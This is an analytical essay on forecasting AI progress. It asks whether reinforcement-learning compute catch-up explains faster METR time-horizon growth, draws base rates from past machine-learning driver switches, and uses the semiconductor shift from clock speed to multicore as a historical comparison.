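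METR's November update included tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. To learn whether that improvement has sped up, evaluators would need results from older models on the same tasks. Without those results, a forecaster should not assume that a doubling time measured on software also applies to choosing research questions.

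## Telling a temporary catch-up from a lasting change of pace

Progress can speed up for a while because companies use very little compute on a new driver at first. If a method takes 1% of a company's training compute, the company can give it ten times as much without buying more chips. Once the method takes up a large part of the total, its compute can grow only as fast as the total does. Several forecasters argued in 2025 and early 2026 that reinforcement learning (RL) was catching up in this way and that AI progress would slow when the catch-up ended. The public evidence mostly supports them on RL compute, but METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November 2026.

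### The arithmetic of catching up

Suppose RL uses 1% as much compute as the largest training runs. RL compute grows tenfold every four months, or three orders of magnitude a year. Compute for the largest runs grows fourfold a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. The gap is two orders of magnitude and shrinks by 2.4 a year, so RL catches up in 2 / 2.4 = 0.83 years, or about ten months. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the largest runs, about fourfold a year.

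The table shows how many months RL needs to reach parity from other starting points and at other growth rates.

| RL compute at the start, relative to the largest runs | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1% | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 15 | 20 |

At the middle growth rate, a forecaster who misjudges the starting point by a factor of ten gets the end date of a catch-up wrong by only five months. That date is therefore fairly easy to predict, even with poor data on compute.

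Suppose a capability index gains 6 points a year from everything except RL, plus 2 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. It rises by 12 points a year during the catch-up and by 7.2 afterwards. The earlier gains remain, but the pace drops by two-fifths. During the catch-up, the index rises just as it would if the pace had doubled permanently.

The example assumes that each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same amount, which is roughly true only in the middle of RL's S-curve.

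### How much room RL had in 2025

In *How far can reasoning models scale?*, published in May 2025, Josh You of Epoch AI tried to estimate when RL would reach parity. OpenAI had shown a chart in which o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1, which was released four months before o3. Josh You concluded that the chart showed only RL compute, because it included a version of o1 that had a ten-thousandth of o3's compute but scored about 25% on the AIME mathematics competition. That score would be unlikely for a model with so little training in total.

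OpenAI gave no absolute figures, so You looked at reasoning models whose developers had published more:

| Model | RL compute | Share of the base model's pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 6 × 10^23 FLOPs | about 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | about 10^23 FLOPs | under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | under 10^20 FLOPs | under 0.01% |

R1 is the best guide to o1 because the two had similar scores. The other two models needed little RL partly because their developers had first trained them on solutions written by existing reasoning models. A company at the frontier can't do this because it has no stronger model to copy from.

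If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, then o3 used about 6 × 10^24 FLOPs for RL, or 6% of a 10^26 FLOP training run. At the growth rates above, RL would have reached parity with a run of that size about six months after o3's release in April 2025. The largest runs were already somewhat bigger than 10^26, which would delay parity by a few months. You's own conclusion was that RL would probably converge with the frontier by 2026 and then grow about fourfold a year.

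Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) started from a higher guess, that o3's RL had used about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. That left room for RL compute to grow roughly 30 times, which would take about seven months at the same growth rates. The two estimates still imply similar dates for when that room runs out.

You was much less certain about capability than about compute. In You's view, progress "may" slow after parity and could slow earlier if companies ran out of suitable problems to train on. Progress could also continue if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains so far.

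### Two forecasts of a slowdown

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI compute on LessWrong, made a stronger version of the argument in 2025. Nesov thought RL had almost caught up with pretraining in xAI's Grok 4 and possibly in GPT-5. If the acceleration stopped soon, it would only move the long-term trend in time horizons forward once, by less than a year. Nesov expected total training compute to keep growing at the same pace until the data centers of 2026 were in use, and then more slowly.

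The invented index gives a similar result. RL compute grows 100-fold relative to the largest runs, which adds 4 points. At the later pace of 7.2 points a year, 4 points is a lead of just under seven months.

In February 2026, one forecaster used METR's revised time horizons, which were growing about tenfold a year instead of the earlier threefold. He or she predicted that growth would return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL made up a sizable part of compute spending. Two years of fast growth would still leave time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, which equals roughly two extra years of progress at the earlier pace. The forecaster also said progress might speed up instead if AI systems became useful enough in research.

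The two forecasts differ on the size of the lead because they assume fast periods of different lengths. When the pace doubles, each year of fast growth brings progress forward by one year. Nesov's estimate therefore required the fast period to last less than a year. By November 2026 it had lasted about two years, even counting from October 2024, the later of Epoch AI's two estimated dates for the break. Either the catch-up was larger than Nesov expected or other drivers had taken over.

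The February forecast has done better than METR's doubling time alone suggests, partly because its window runs to the end of 2027. A slowdown is also hard to detect quickly. In the data behind the forecast, the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate, according to METR. If doubling times had gone from 3.5 months back to 7 in February 2026, the two paths would not have differed by a factor of 2.3 until October. Kinniment and colleagues fitted their trend to many models, which helps, but their November result is still weak evidence for or against a slowdown that began in the summer.

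The time horizons themselves are also ambiguous. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025. A year later, the slow path would have reached about 17 hours and the fast path about 57. METR reported up to 27 hours, which is closer to the slow path. This comparison is weaker evidence than the fitted trend because METR had switched to harder tasks in the meantime. It is still a reason not to treat the forecast as refuted.

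### How large RL became

xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that RL had reached the scale of pretraining by July 2025, earlier than You expected for the industry. A second case comes from Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), which reports that Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, spent more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Cursor had increased RL twentyfold on the same base.

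Digital Applied's evidence does not support its conclusion that post-training now takes more compute than pretraining at frontier labs in general. Cursor makes a specialised coding model, so it has more reason to concentrate on RL than a company that trains a general model from scratch. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not appear to have published how they split compute between pretraining and post-training for any 2026 model.

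OpenAI's product history is indirect evidence that it too relied heavily on RL. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL compute. A company that keeps increasing RL compute tenfold for that long will use up most of the room for further increases, unless it started with almost no RL compute.

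RL compute at the leading companies therefore probably stopped growing tenfold every few months by some point in 2026, though this has not been established. This part of the catch-up forecasts was reasonable and may well have been right.

The mistake was to infer that capability would slow at the same time. That would follow only if RL compute had caused the acceleration, each further increase brought no larger a gain than before, and no other driver improved. Grok 4 was early evidence that RL's share of compute is a poor guide to capability. It had a time horizon of 1 hour 50 minutes on METR's tests. GPT-5, released a month later, probably used a smaller share of its compute on RL, yet it reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

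### Why the pace held

Better RL methods can replace some of the lost growth in compute, but probably not all of it. During the catch-up, RL compute grew 1,000-fold a year. If it now grows fourfold a year, methods would have to become 250 times more efficient each year for RL to contribute as much as before. Redwood Research estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress of all kinds had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 4.5 each year. RL is newer than pretraining and may have improved faster than that, but it is very unlikely to have improved 250-fold a year.

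More and better practice problems could also have helped. Redwood Research thought in 2025 that a shortage of useful RL environments (the tasks a model practises on and the program that scores them) was limiting RL more than compute was. If so, RL could keep improving after parity as companies built more environments.

Renewed pretraining is a stronger explanation, at least for OpenAI. After 18 months on one base model, the company began releasing models with much lower loss, a change Cotra and Denain date to February 2026. A new base model would have raised scores directly. It would also have increased the gains from the existing RL budget if RL adds more to a better-pretrained model, as Shen and colleagues found in chess.

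The fast pace could still be temporary. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on delayed pretraining work, one temporary boost may have begun as another ended. The trend line would look steady, but it would continue only as long as companies kept finding neglected drivers to increase.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes another possible source of gains. Early reasoning models benefited from longer answers only up to about the length they were trained on, but some newer models keep improving far beyond that length. For example, a model trained on attempts of 100,000 tokens might make good use of 10 million on a hard problem. Companies can then get better results on long tasks without running RL on equally long attempts, which would otherwise be one of the main costs after parity. Tillman expects this ability to improve as models manage their working notes better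 and work in teams. He presents it as a likely cause of faster progress but does not measure how much it has added.

AI assistance with research could turn a temporary acceleration into a lasting one, because better models would help researchers find the next improvement. METR spent 11 weeks studying the rough doubling in the pace of progress at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis, and the figure falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies.

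METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That does not rule out an RL catch-up, because a company can shift compute from pretraining to RL while its total grows at the usual rate. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR compared the recent pace with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's RL speed-up came a year after OpenAI's, that baseline covers Anthropic's slow period, and some of the doubling is a late catch-up.

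Mowshowitz finds the acceleration more convincing because it is clearer when unreleased models are included. If only public models are counted, a single jump at Claude Mythos could explain the scores. Popst, commenting on the Alignment Forum, argues that the industry's acceleration began at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have helped researchers much, and that companies were rapidly scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. The timing argument is persuasive for 2024, but it doesn't settle whether AI assistance became the cause in 2026, when the tools were far better.

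### Signs to watch while it is happening

A driver's share of spending limits how much longer its catch-up can last. Spending on a driver with a 10% share can grow at most tenfold relative to the total, while spending on one with a 50% share can only double. This limit depends on which total the forecaster uses. In a study of OpenAI and the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of the compute each spent on research and development. If a company spends $1 billion on research and development compute, including $100 million on a final run that is half reinforcement learning (RL), then RL is 50% of the run but only 5% of the larger budget. The company could still expand RL severalfold by running fewer experiments, though it would then discover fewer improvements.

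Comparing models at fixed cost shows whether progress depends on a rise in spending that has to end. If new models beat old ones with the same training compute and the same cost per task, methods are improving, and that improvement need not stop at parity. METR's finding about training compute at Anthropic, which Lorica reports, only partly meets this test. It rules out faster growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, but newer models may still have used more compute than older ones.

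Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* includes a simple check for inference, which is to compare how fast inference costs and time horizons double. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year while the cost of a task at the horizon doubles every two months, that cost grows 64-fold over the year, and AI becomes more than six times as expensive for the same amount of work. Redwood Research found no such rise in its data on METR's tasks. A fall in the cost of reaching a fixed score is less informative, because such costs fall quickly anyway, as Epoch AI has found.

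Forecasters can tell whether a driver has improved models generally by checking for gains outside the domains it targets. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, whose conditions RL training had not targeted. That result fits a narrow catch-up in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America similarly reports that in METR's November tests, models improved exponentially on checkable tasks but had weaker results on tasks that need judgment.

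Data from inside the companies supports the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of real research tasks that models at OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with the length that benchmark trends imply for the same models. The benchmark figure was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. OpenAI's real-world figure also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trends predicted. The exact ratios are unreliable because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from capability scores. The slower growth matters more, because a constant ratio would not affect a forecast of pace.

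Researchers who train models disagree about how far RL's benefits spread. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra says RL already produces some general improvement. Millidge therefore considers it unlikely that AI will master everything people turn into a training environment but remain much less useful in real work. A forecaster can test that view by tracking progress on tasks that companies have not trained on. If that progress speeds up a year or so after progress in coding does, the change is probably broad enough to outlast RL's catch-up.

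## Earlier shifts in machine learning as a base rate

The main driver of machine learning changed several times before 2020, so forecasters can use past changes to estimate how often they happen and how they affect the pace of progress. Counting the changes of the past 14 years gives about a 58% chance of at least one more within three years, although other reasonable ways of counting give 28% to 72%. The effect on the pace of progress is harder to predict. Image recognition improved several times faster after its main driver changed, while top chess ratings rose no more than usual in the year that chess's main driver changed, then leveled off.

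### Choosing the cases

A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one for their frequency to serve as a starting estimate, or base rate. The estimate depends heavily on which cases get in, so a forecaster should write down the rule before looking at the trends. A workable rule has three conditions:

1. A different input or method began to account for most of the gains of the best systems.
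2. Most leading developers adopted it within about three years.
3. Some measure of performance covers the years before and after the change.

The rule counts a switch whether or not the trend changed. A forecaster who started by looking for changes in the trend would find only the switches that caused one, and could not learn how often switches leave the trend unchanged.

Computer chess had a bend without a switch in 2008. The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rated programs from 1984 to 2023 by playing them against one another, recorded a rise of 303 Elo points in the top rating that year, compared with about 50 in a normal year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts this as a jump of about four years' progress. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that the association had moved to faster computers just as a new version of the program Rybka took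 the lead. The average program gained 120 points at the time. Both changes extended the existing approach, so 2008 fails the first condition. The top rating rose by only 3 points over the next five years, which brought the average gain since 2007 back to 51 points a year.

### Chess and Go

For decades, chess programs searched through possible moves and scored the resulting positions with formulas written by experts. Faster search was the main driver of progress. Grace cites an estimate that a program had to run six times as fast to search one level deeper. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* attributes roughly half of the long-run gains to better hardware, though the estimates are noisy.

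In August 2020 the open-source chess program Stockfish added a small neural network that could score positions in place of its formulas. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports gains of 93 and 89 Elo points in two large tests. Stockfish had previously gained 150 points in about two years, so the network's gain equaled a little over a year of progress. Over the five years to 2021, which include the switch, Stockfish gained about 80 points a year, hardly more than before. *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports an even smaller effect in an outside test, a 600-game tournament in which the old and new versions performed almost identically.

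On the Swedish list, the top rating rose by 48 points a year from 2013 to 2019, by 44 in 2020, and by about 4 a year from 2020 to 2023. The slowdown may partly reflect the measure, because a better program has fewer chances to win as play gets closer to perfect. In Stockfish's two tests, 45% of the fast games ended in draws, compared with 61% of the games with more time and processing power. Developers have still found improvements, and Stockfish 18 beat version 17 by up to 46 points.

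Go programs switched methods twice. Around 2006 they first moved to Monte Carlo tree search, in which a program plays out many simulated games and favors the moves that lead to the most wins. Grace measured earlier progress from matches in which strong young players gave the computer a head start of several stones. Programs improved by a little under one stone a year in the 1990s, but unevenly. The handicap they needed fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change during another three. From 2009 to 2013 Zen, a leading program of the new type, rose by close to one dan a year. A dan is a rank worth roughly one stone, so the new method raised the pace only slightly, if at all.

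The second switch, to deep neural networks, was far more abrupt. DeepMind reported in early 2016 that its program AlphaGo had won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,080 Elo points. Earlier programs gained roughly 100 points from each doubling of computing power, and less as they improved, so they would have needed well over ten doublings to catch up. That March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best human players, four games to one. Handicap games against people then stopped being a useful measure, so the pace of progress after that is hard to compare with the pace before.

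### Images and translation

In the ImageNet competition, programs made five guesses at the label for each photograph, and it counted as an error if none was right. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification*. No team got below 25% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, a deep neural network trained on graphics chips, reached 15.3% or 16.4%, depending on the version, while the best system using older methods had an error rate of 26.2%. By 2015 the winning network had an error rate of 3.57%, below a trained human annotator's 5.1%.

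Image-recognition error rates fell by at most 11% in the year before the switch, by at least 34% in the year of AlexNet, and by about 40% a year over the next three. In percentage points, the pace rose only from about 3 a year to about 4, but the proportional measure is more informative because an error rate cannot fall below zero. The earlier pace, though, is calculated from only one year-to-year change. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also had only two earlier years of data when it concluded that AlexNet was not a jump of more than ten years' progress.

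Evidence on translation is thinner. In late 2016 Google switched from a system that assembled translations from stored phrases to a neural network. Google's human evaluators found about 60% fewer errors than with the old system on a set of simple sentences. No good yearly record covers both types of system. Among neural systems, a 2017 model matched a 2014 one on a standard English–French test with 61 times less training compute, an improvement of about fourfold a year.

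### What the transformer was worth

The 2017 translation model was a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Earlier models were mostly recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and keep a running summary. A transformer compares all the tokens in a passage directly, so chips can process them in parallel during training.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the value of switching to transformers from about 230 models released between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods make each parameter and each token of text count for more every year, then added a term that lowers the loss of transformers by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6%, equivalent to the reduction from using 7.2 times the training compute.

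The same data imply that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months. The transformer's 7.2-fold gain is 2.85 halvings, so Epoch AI equates the transformer with almost two years of algorithmic progress, and the Chinchilla correction to the balance of model size and training text with 8 to 16 months. The transformer estimate is rough, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7 times more compute, or 14 months to almost four years of progress.

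To check whether algorithmic progress had sped up, Ho and colleagues also compared the halving time before and after the start of each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but differed only slightly around the other four dates. They found no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, though their data were too noisy to rule out a modest one.

A single multiplier may understate the transformer's effect. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9 times at a fairly high loss to 29 times at a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute used for notable models in 2023 gave an advantage of 352 times. The Chinchilla correction, whose benefit also grows with scale,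 contributed a further factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together contributed 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360, and the transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

If this is right, much of the apparent progress in algorithms after 2017 came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which brought larger gains as companies bought more compute. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large transformers of the same design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers. A steady trend after a switch is therefore weak evidence that researchers keep finding new methods at the same rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) estimates that, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction,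 core training methods have probably improved less than tenfold since 2018, though it describes this as a non-expert's quick estimate.

The figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, since the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had only 29 million parameters. Nobody has tuned LSTMs at large scale, so their disadvantage may be smaller than it looks. The distortion also matters less over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a company that compares this year's methods with last year's. The new methods look about 3 times as efficient if the new model has three times the compute of the old one, and 2.5 times as efficient if compute is equal. The distortion can be much larger in a comparison that covers a decade, like the one by Ho and colleagues.

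| Switch | Pace before | Jump | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, tree search, about 2006 | Just under 1 stone a year | None visible | About 1 stone a year |
| Images, deep networks, 2012 | Errors fell by at most 11% a year | At least 34% fewer errors | Errors fell by about 40% a year |
| Go, deep networks, 2016 | About 1 stone a year | About 1,080 Elo points | No comparable record |
| Translation, neural networks, 2016 | No comparable record | About 60% fewer errors | No comparable record |
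| Language, transformer, 2017 | Compute needed halved about every 8 months | Worth 7.2 times more compute | Little changed at most cutoffs |
| Chess, neural evaluation, 2020 | 48 Elo points a year | No more than a normal year's gain | 4 Elo points a year |

Only image recognition has a clear jump followed by a steeper trend. A forecaster who expects a switch should therefore not assume that progress will speed up.

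### Whether the cycles are getting shorter

An October 2026 study by Lu, Bao and colleagues, *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, suggests that the ideas that follow each breakthrough now run out sooner. The researchers analyzed 7.18 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. They counted a noun as an active idea once at least ten papers had used it in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years out of regular use. They then fitted S-curves to the number of active ideas before 2012, from 2012 to 2017, and after 2017.

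Each breakthrough raised the ceiling on the number of active ideas, but the number later fell below the fitted curve. The shortfall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the transformer. Since large language models took off in 2022, the number has started to bend downward before reaching a new ceiling. Lu and colleagues found a similar cycle in structural biology.

The period since 2022 is too short for a firm conclusion. The earlier fits are fragile, because each curve has six adjustable parameters and the period from 2012 to 2017 has only about six yearly values. Nouns in papers are also a poor guide to capability, because benchmark scores began to rise faster in 2024, in the same period that the number of active ideas began to fall.

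Even if the result holds, its effect on the base rate is unclear. If a driver is exhausted earlier, companies have a reason to switch sooner. But Lu and colleagues argue that a field that concentrates on one approach uses up the variety of ideas that the next approach would come from, which could delay a switch.

### From a count to a probability

Four changes since 2012 affected most of the field: deep neural networks in 2012, the transformer in 2017, large-scale pretraining around 2020 and reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024. The switches to neural networks in Go, translation and chess do not count separately, because they extended the 2012 change to new subjects.

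Four switches in 14 years is a rate of 0.29 a year. If switches are equally likely at any time, the chance of at least one within t years is

P = 1 − e^(−rate × t)

The chance of at least one shift in three years is then 1 − e^(−0.86), or about 58%. Because the rate is estimated from only four events, its 95% interval is wide, from 0.08 to 0.73 a year. The three-year chance could be anywhere from 21% to 89%, even if everyone agreed on what to count.

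People do not agree on what to count, and the answer moves with the rule:

| Rule | Switches | Years | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field-wide changes since 2012 | 4 | 14 | 58% |
| The same, without the change that opens the period | 3 | 14 | 47% |
| Only changes followed by clearly faster progress (2012 and 2024) | 2 | 14 | 35% |
| Also neural translation in 2016 and renewed pretraining in 2026 | 6 | 14 | 72% |
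| Field-wide changes since 1990, if none before 2012 qualifies | 4 | 36 | 28% |

The second row corrects a common mistake. A period that starts with an event contains one more event than expected for its length, so 58% is probably a little high. Without other information, 50% is a reasonable starting point.

That figure applies to AI in general, and a single subject can go much longer without a switch. The Swedish chess list shows one switch in 39 years, which implies about a 7% chance of a switch in any three years. The higher general rate suits language models better, because one new training method can improve them at many tasks at once.

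### Objections to the reference class

The list looks more orderly in hindsight than events did at the time. Researchers proposed many replacements for the transformer that never took over, and nobody counts them. Leaving them out makes any particular candidate look more promising than it is, though it doesn't inflate the number of switches. The count for the most recent years may be too low because, as Gundlach and colleagues note, methods whose benefits grow with scale can seem unimpressive in small experiments.

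The AI winters, when funding and interest collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, are a more serious problem for this base rate. A count that starts in 2012 leaves out the decades when neural networks were a minority approach. Starting in 1990 lowers the three-year chance of a shift to 28%, but the count still does not measure how often progress stalls. For example, top chess ratings barely moved for five years after 2008, and older image recognition methods were stuck at an error rate of about 26% when AlexNet appeared. A forecaster needs a separate probability that the current driver fades before a replacement is ready.

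Spending is also far larger now than in the past, and the extra experiments it funds could make switches more frequent. But rapid growth in spending is not new. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) found that designers in five fields, including chess and Go, spent more to increase their computing power faster than hardware improved. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute for notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year. Yet the gaps between the four switches were five, three and four years, with no clear shortening. If spending has nevertheless doubled the rate of switches, the chance of a switch within three years rises from 58% to 82%. If the rate has instead halved because good ideas have become harder to find, the chance falls to 35%.

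## The semiconductor move from clock speed to multicore

Around 2004, the main driver of progress in computer processors changed. For decades, chipmakers had made programs run faster mainly by raising the clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. When clock speeds stalled near 4 gigahertz (4 billion steps a second), chipmakers began putting several processors, called cores, on each chip. The industry had published detailed forecasts for years beforehand, so we can check which trends a forecaster could have relied on.

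### Why clock speeds stalled

A processor consists of transistors, tiny switches that turn current on and off. The power it uses for switching, in the formula that Hennessy (2020) gives, is

power = C × V² × f

Here f is the clock speed, V is the supply voltage and C is the capacitance, the charge the circuits have to move per volt. Almost all of this power turns into heat.

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink a transistor and its voltage in the same proportion. If both shrink to 0.7 of their old values, the transistor's capacitance also falls to 0.7, the square of its voltage falls to 0.49, and it can switch 1.4 times as fast. Its power use is proportional to the product of these three quantities, so it falls by about half. The transistor also takes up about half the area, so the chip can hold twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times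 as fast, without getting any hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling.

Chipmakers could keep raising clock speeds by shrinking transistors only while voltages kept falling. A transistor turns on when its voltage passes a threshold, so a lower supply voltage needs a lower threshold, or the transistor switches slowly. But a transistor with a low threshold never turns off completely, and current leaks through it. *ITRS-2001 Overview* (Kahng, 2002) describes the industry's shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which was to cut the supply voltage from 1.2 volts in 2001 to 0.4 in 2016, with leakage projected to rise a thousandfold. In practice, voltages did not fall much below 1 volt. If voltage stays the same, shrinking a transistor's dimensions to 0.7 times their previous size and raising the clock speed 1.4-fold doubles the heat from each square millimeter.

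Designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard scaling allowed. ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001) explains that clock speeds had doubled with each generation of transistors. Faster transistors contributed a factor of 1.4, and giving the processor less to do in each step contributed another 1.4. The second method could not continue for long because each step has to be long enough to do something useful. Voltage had fallen by only 15% per generation. By those figures, heat per square millimeter was doubling every generation. This helps explain why clock speeds flattened in 2003, even though Dennard scaling did not end completely until about 2012.

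One source of leakage was the insulating layer inside each transistor, which had become so thin that it was "running out of atoms", as the Intel engineer Rusu put it. A new material in Intel's 45-nanometer chips cut leakage through that layer more than 25-fold, but clock speeds did not rise because voltages still could not fall much.

### Which trends survived

Intel's clock speeds rose from 0.1 gigahertz in 1991 to 2.0 in 2001 and 3.8 in 2005 (Young, *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, 2005). That is 35% a year for a decade, then 17% a year. After 2005 they hardly rose. The National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) attributes this to power consumption and lists a 4.7-gigahertz IBM processor as a possible exception.

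Single cores kept getting faster at running one program even as growth in clock speed slowed, because designers could still add more fast memory to the chip and get more work done in each clock cycle. The table shows how quickly the year's best score rose on SPECint, a standard set of test programs.

| Period | Growth per year | Time to double | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until about 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | Complex instruction designs |
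| 1986 to about 2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | Simpler instructions, several run at once, and faster clocks |
| 2003 to 2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | End of Dennard scaling, move to several cores |
| 2011 to 2015 | 12% | 6.1 years | Limits on how much programs gain from more cores |
| After 2015 | 3% | 23 years | Few easy improvements left |

Processors became about 8 times faster between 2003 and 2015, but would have become about 150 times faster if they had kept improving at 52% a year. A forecaster who extrapolated from the previous 17 years of steady growth would therefore have overestimated 2015 speeds by a factor of 18. Data from before 1986 would have helped the forecaster see that the 52% rate was not permanent.

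Experts agreed that progress had slowed but disagreed about how much. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (Preshing, 2012) reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted that single programs would run 19% faster each year, then put the real figure closer to 5%. Chuck Moore of AMD showed a graph on which performance had started to fall. The SPECint figure for those years is much higher, partly because the best scores also reflect better compilers, the software that translates programs for the processor.

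Transistor counts kept growing, though more slowly than before. In 1975 Gordon Moore of Intel had predicted that they would double every two years. By 2018 Intel's processors had about a fifteenth as many transistors as he had predicted, which put them roughly eight years behind. If the whole gap opened after 2000, transistor counts still doubled about every three and a half years between then and 2018.

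Chip makers used the extra transistors for more cores because bigger cores added too little speed for their area. According to the ITRS, a new core design typically took up two to three times the area of the old one and was only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Two copies of the old core would fit in that area and could do up to twice the work. Slower cores also save power. If a designer lowers both clock speed and voltage by 20%, a core uses about half as much power (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as the original one and do 60% more work, if the program can divide its work between them.

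Performance on that kind of work therefore kept rising after 2004. Heat still set a limit, and many chips now slow their clocks or switch off idle cores to stay cool.

### Forecasts of 29 gigahertz

More than 800 people contributed to the 2001 roadmap, which covered the next 15 years. The table compares the roadmap's projected clock speeds, in gigahertz, with those in later editions and those of ordinary desktop chips.

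| Year | 2001 forecast | 2005 forecast | 2007 forecast | Desktop chips as built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 | 5.2 | | 3.8 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.9 | under 4 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 23.0 | 7.3 | about 4 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 39.7 | 9.2 | about 4 |

The 2001 forecast was too high by a factor of about seven for 2016, and the 2005 forecast by a factor of ten. In 2001 the industry's planners had already written that clock speeds could not keep doubling every generation, and that processors built in the usual way would eventually exceed their power limits more than 20-fold. They also expected each chip to have several cores, with the number doubling every generation. They were right that additional cores would drive progress next, but they still assumed that clock speed would keep improving as fast as individual transistors did, at about 17% a year.

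The 2005 forecast is harder to excuse, because Intel had abandoned its plans for a 4-gigahertz chip the previous autumn. *Chip Industry Entering New Era* (2005) reports that in July 2005 Bob Doering, an industry representative on the roadmap committee, still called the new edition "significantly more aggressive" on several measures of scaling. The planners raised their clock speed forecast for 2010 by 31%. Most of that increase seems to come from their new assumption that a processor could finish a step in the time of 12 basic switching operations instead of 16. That change alone would add 33%.

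A simple check would have exposed the problem. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2005) forecasts that between 2008 and 2020 the number of transistors on a high-performance chip will grow 16-fold and the clock speed 6.7-fold. Voltage falls from 1.0 to 0.7 volts, which halves its square, and capacitance per transistor should fall to about a quarter as the parts shrink. Together these changes would multiply power by about 13, yet the document keeps maximum power at 198 watts throughout. The forecasts could all come true only if a much smaller share of the transistors switched in each clock cycle.

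Past success may have made the planners overconfident. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) noted that chip makers were reaching the 2.1 gigahertz that the roadmap's 1999 edition had forecast for that year. The roadmap was also partly a list of targets for suppliers. In 2007 the planners cut their forecast for clock speed growth to 8% a year, though speeds were already visibly flat. Kahng explains in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that they feared a forecast of zero would stall innovation that other products needed. A forecaster who uses an industry's numbers should find out whether they are predictions or goals.

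Some readers treated the roadmap figures as predictions. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, follows measured speeds up to 1999 with roadmap figures for 2001 to 2016.

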